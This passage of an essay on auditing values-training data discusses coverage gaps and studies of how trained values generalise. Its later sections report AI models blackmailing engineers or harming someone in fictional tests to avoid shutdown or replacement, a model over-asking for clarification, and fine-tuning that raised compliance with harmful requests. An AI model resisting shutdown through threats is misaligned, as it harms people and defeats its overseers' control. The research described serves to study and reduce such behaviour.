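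This method is good at finding disagreements about subjects OpenAI has already thought of, but much worse at finding subjects it missed, because the company chose the prompts. Participants could write their own criteria for judging the replies, so they could raise a consideration the company had overlooked in a particular conversation, but not add a new conversation.

OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec and adopted some of them. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind. When a company revises its principles to match what participants said, their agreement with the new version is no longer independent evidence. The company would need new people, and preferably new prompts, to test that version.

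### When the teams disagree

A critic could object that comparing a company's list with the public's only replaces one set of priorities with another. The public list in Anthropic's document includes rules that a response should be the "least scary" and show the least jealousy towards humans, which may come more from films about robots than from a considered view of what a chatbot should do. The demand for information that reflects all sides may be a particular concern of Americans, who are used to bitter political arguments. People sampled in another country, or in the same country ten years later, would probably produce a different list.

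The objection is right that a public sample is not a neutral standard. Its views carry special weight in a descriptive dataset, but popularity alone can't justify a principle in a normative one. The developer may also know things that participants don't. OpenAI points out that people who judge one conversation at a time can't see risks that arise only at scale, such as the use of a permissive rule to manipulate millions of people. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss any inconvenient public view, so it should publish each proposal it rejects, with its reasons.

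Comparing two lists is still useful because it turns a vague worry about bias into specific disagreements. The next step is to show each team the categories that only the other team included. If the Chicago team agrees that it should have thought of the examples about a daughter-in-law's duties, the developer has found a gap. If the team replies that the subject falls outside the domain, the description of the domain needs to be clearer. If the team thinks that daughters-in-law have no such duties, the two teams have a moral disagreement, which more counting can't settle. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants and admits that it may have misread what they wanted.

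## Whether coverage in the data predicts the model's values

The invented Chicago dataset had no examples about a daughter-in-law's duties. A model trained on it might still give good advice on the subject by applying what it learned about sons and daughters, or what it learned in its first stage of training. It might also give bad advice on subjects with hundreds of examples. A developer who finds a subject missing from the data therefore needs to know how likely the model is to handle that subject badly.

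### Cutting a hole in the data

A developer could find out by making a gap on purpose. Suppose a dataset includes honesty in health care. The developer trains one model on all of it, and a second after replacing every example about honesty in health care with one about something else, so that both models see the same amount of data. A third model gets no values training. All three then answer new questions about honesty in health care, written by people who haven't seen the training examples. If the scores are $s_{\text{all}}$, $s_{\text{hole}}$ and $s_0$, the share of the benefit that survives the hole is

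$$T = \frac{s_{\text{hole}} - s_0}{s_{\text{all}} - s_0}$$

If the three models score 70%, 60% and 40%, $T$ is two thirds, so the second model would have learned most of the lesson from the other examples. A $T$ near zero means that it learned almost none of what was missing from its data. If the first model scores no better than the third, $T$ has no meaning, because the first model didn't learn the lesson even though its data included those examples.

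The developer would need to repeat this for several parts of the domain, since honesty in a hospital may be easy to infer from honesty at work, while mourning customs may be hard to infer from anything else. The developer should also repeat training with different random settings, because two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Nobody seems to have published the full experiment for a broad values dataset, but several recent studies include parts of it.

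### Opinions on questions that training left out

The closest study, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides. It used 200 questions comparing Democrats with Republicans, 156 comparing college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and 104 comparing evangelical Protestants with everyone else. The researchers rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each for training and kept the other half for testing. They varied the share of training answers that came from the first group in each pair from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points, and trained three small models using five sequences of methods.

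To measure a model's lean, the researchers took the answers that matched either group and calculated how far the share matching the first group was from 50%. A model that exactly reproduced the mixture in its data would have an average lean of 27 percentage points across the eleven mixtures. The table shows results averaged over the three models.

| Groups compared | Lean on covered questions | Lean on uncovered questions | Uncovered as a share of covered |
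|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 35.5 | 21.2 | 60% |
| Education | 34.0 | 10.6 | 31% |
| Religion | 36.3 | 20.3 | 56% |

The models exaggerated the mixture of training answers on covered questions and carried a weaker version of it over to the others. On uncovered questions, making the data more one-sided had little further effect on the models' lean once about 70% of the training answers came from one group.

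Opinions linked to party may have spread further than those linked to education because they tend to go together. Someone who knows a person's view on gun laws can often guess their view on climate policy, and models can learn such links from ordinary text. Chance also inflates the education figure, since a model that answered at random would still show an average lean of about five points on that many questions.

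These results probably underestimate the effect of a real gap in coverage. The uncovered questions came from the same surveys and divided the same groups, so a model that had learned to answer like a Democrat could also do so on the new questions. A model trained on a dataset that never mentions mourning customs has no such pattern to apply to them.

The same researchers also found that balanced data doesn't guarantee a balanced model. They took models that leaned strongly towards one party and trained them on evenly split preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. The models stayed close to their original positions. Supervised fine-tuning on evenly split examples, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, did bring them back to roughly 50%. Bhatia and colleagues likewise found that supervised fine-tuning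 did most to set a model's positions, even with general instruction data that wasn't designed to teach values. An auditor who examines only the preference data may therefore miss the data that has more influence on the model's values.

### From one value to another

Training on a value seems to carry over well to new descriptions of the same value. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), researchers trained three models to give lower ratings to one of Schwartz's ten values at a time. On descriptions outside the training data, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, while ratings of the other values moved by only 0.2 to 0.6. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of behaviour, but these suggest that examples of one value can't be relied on to teach another.

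Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this with dilemmas in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained models on one at a time, and measured how often each model then acted on the others. For the preference training, they searched six public datasets, including HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, for pairs in which one reply clearly fitted the value better. They dropped 17 of the 66 values, about a quarter, because they couldn't find enough pairs. Their rules made the shortage somewhat worse, since they wanted 4,000 pairs per value and didn't use any pair twice.

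The researchers then tried to predict how much training on one value would change another. This tests the effect of training more directly than Ye and colleagues did when they used groups of values to predict which of two finished models was safer. Similarity between the two values' written descriptions barely predicted the change, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted it better, with a correlation of 0.45. An auditor therefore can't assume that if the data has no examples of a value, the model will learn it from examples of a similarly defined one.

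Training on a good trait can also strengthen a bad one. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised 24 traits one at a time and found that the other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning for virtue ethics made them more spiteful. Each combination was run once, with 50 training examples, so individual results could be flukes. But the general pattern was fairly consistent between models. Predictions based on the effects in other models had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual side effects, compared with about 0.35 for forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which had seen the trait definitions but not the results. A small trial run may therefore predict side effects better than a careful reading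 of the data.

### Teaching compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to teach compassion for animals partly because ordinary training data contains little about it, which makes the effect of adding it easier to see. They had a language model write a few thousand documents, such as institutional reports, that linked concern for animals with good results and with being a helpful AI assistant. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on these documents and another on a similar number of questions and answers about animals. A separate model then graded both copies' answers to 26 questions about subjects such as farming, wildlife and research.

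| Further training on unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The model trained on the documents had a large advantage at first, possibly in part because it saw about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage then disappeared, but this doesn't mean that either model had lost its compassion for animals, since both had been trained on it. The other model's score rose by 11 points while it trained on examples unrelated to animals, so the test probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. That skill is a source of construct-irrelevant variance in the test itself.

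The researchers also found that compassion spread to humans, whom the documents never mentioned. A model trained on the documents showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after further training. This is encouraging, but the documents repeatedly used phrases such as "sentient beings", which includes humans, and models learn a lot about kindness to people from ordinary text. It would be more useful to train a model on compassion for people and test it on animals, because most values datasets are more likely to neglect animals.

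The effect of a gap also depends on later training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a follow-up, reports that later training in helpfulness weakened compassion for animals, while training in coding preserved it, with two datasets and two training methods. Developers should therefore test the effect of leaving a gap in the data on models that have completed all later training, because a value that the dataset covers well may not last.

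### A survey turned into preference pairs

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from a survey with nationally representative samples in 92 countries. They kept the questions about how people ought to behave or what they should aim for, and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. They then used language models to turn the answers of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries into dilemmas, each with one reply that fitted the respondent's values and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

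The researchers trained a separate model for each of five countries and tested it on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies. GLOBE describes cultures on nine dimensions, such as planning for the future. The average distance between a model's scores and its country's fell by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, with the other three countries in between. GLOBE's questions and concepts differ from the survey's, so the models had learned something that applied beyond the training questions.

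PLURAL did better than Community Alignment with fewer training examples for both India (18,096 against 53,988) and Brazil (18,157 against 32,648). In a blind comparison, evaluators judged the PLURAL model's replies more typical of their country's values 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could easily be chance. The researchers picked the prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, so the Indian figure would probably be lower on ordinary prompts.

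The comparison doesn't isolate coverage, because PLURAL was written to express values typical of a country, which is what the test measures, whereas Community Alignment records which replies people like. Agarwal and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison for India, using the same procedure and number of examples but replacing the survey answers with invented personas. The personas reduced the error by 7.0% and the survey answers by 18.1%, so the survey answers accounted for part of the improvement.

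Much of what the dataset contained still did not carry over to the models. A simple classifier could use the PLURAL data to identify a respondent's country 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five countries. But the trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries, or 30% with supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. Scores on equality between men and women hardly changed, perhaps because the models' existing safety training conflicted with some countries' views. A developer who audited the data would have correctly found large differences between the countries, but would have been wrong to expect equally large differences between the models.

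### Whether reasons can fill the gaps

Some developers hope to rely less on coverage by teaching models the reasons behind good behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, argues that explaining the company's intentions and reasons makes training more likely to cultivate good values. OpenAI made a similar argument in October 2026 when it retired much of the Model Spec's detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. On this view, a model that understands why it is wrong to deceive a patient could work out why it is wrong to deceive a pensioner about her savings, even with no examples about pensions in its training data.

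There is good evidence that the reasons a model is given affect what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy came to favour cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. An auditor who saw only the cheese examples could not have predicted either result.

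The same researchers compared reasons with coverage directly. They wrote three documents with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third, as long as the second, added many more detailed rules. They tested the trained models as email agents that found out they might be replaced and could prevent it by harming someone. Both longer documents reduced harmful behaviour, so coverage helped, but reasons worked better at stopping models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. In one model, this misuse fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with detailed rules. In the other, it fell from 6% to 0% and 2% respectively.

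*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that released Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model use tools such as email. Counting the values covered in the data would not have revealed this gap, because the data lacked a setting rather than a value. The researchers suspect that models in unfamiliar situations fall back on what they learned from their earliest training data, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

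Adding examples of the missing situations helped less than the researchers expected. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, but its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers then matched that result with a dataset about one twenty-eighth of the size, in which the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This is the strongest evidence that good reasoning can make up for missing situations, although the test covered only three kinds of wrongdoing, all of which nearly everyone would condemn.

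Models can also learn to describe a value before they act on it. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports tests of similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example conversations improved behaviour in situations unlike those in the data. But the first models trained on documents could list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation. A developer shouldn't take a model's ability to recite its principles as evidence that it will apply them to subjects the examples left out.

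### Reasons with something missing

The main objection is that a concern missing from the examples may also be missing from the reasons. Suppose a developer explains good advice only by appeal to the user's freedom and well-being. When a son asks whether he has to visit his ageing father, a model that has learned those reasons well may tell him to do whatever suits him. It may also give this advice more consistently than a model trained on a mixed set of examples, so better generalisation would spread the omission further. In the cheese experiment, each model extended the reason it had been given, and there is no evidence from the experiment that it would have found another.

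Models probably already know about duties to parents from their pretraining text, and a document that asks for good judgment lets them use that knowledge. This is an advantage over a rigid list of rules. But the same text may have given Claude its ideas about blackmail, so developers can't assume that a model will fill gaps in the document with good values.

Researchers could use the hole experiment to test both arguments by training four models: one with examples and reasons concerning family duties, one with only the examples, one with only the reasons, and one with neither. If reasons can replace coverage, the model with only the reasons should do nearly as well as the model with both. If the model with neither does much worse on family duties, general reasons about other values were not enough. The experiments by Li, Kutasov and their colleagues and by Google DeepMind didn't make this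 comparison. They mostly tested whether models applied principles that the developers had thought to include.

### Harmless-looking data

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. This could happen even if a panel approved every example or every category was full. Inspecting the content can show that a subject is missing or that an example is bad, but not that training on the rest will be safe.

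Liu, Xu and colleagues found a related effect in data with no moral content. They had models that leaned towards one group's opinions answer thousands of school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. Smaller models trained on those answers picked up some of the same lean. No taxonomy of values would have detected it, because the answers contained no opinions to label. Developers should therefore record which model wrote the answers throughout the training data, including the parts unrelated to values.

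Even good examples can cause problems when too many of them share the same habit. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they wrote examples in which it did. Each looked reasonable, but the trained model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers then had a language model read batches of examples together and look for habits that came up too often. A panel rating one example at a time would probably have approved them all, so raters should also see large batches. The dataset should also include situations in which the value gives the model no reason to act differently.
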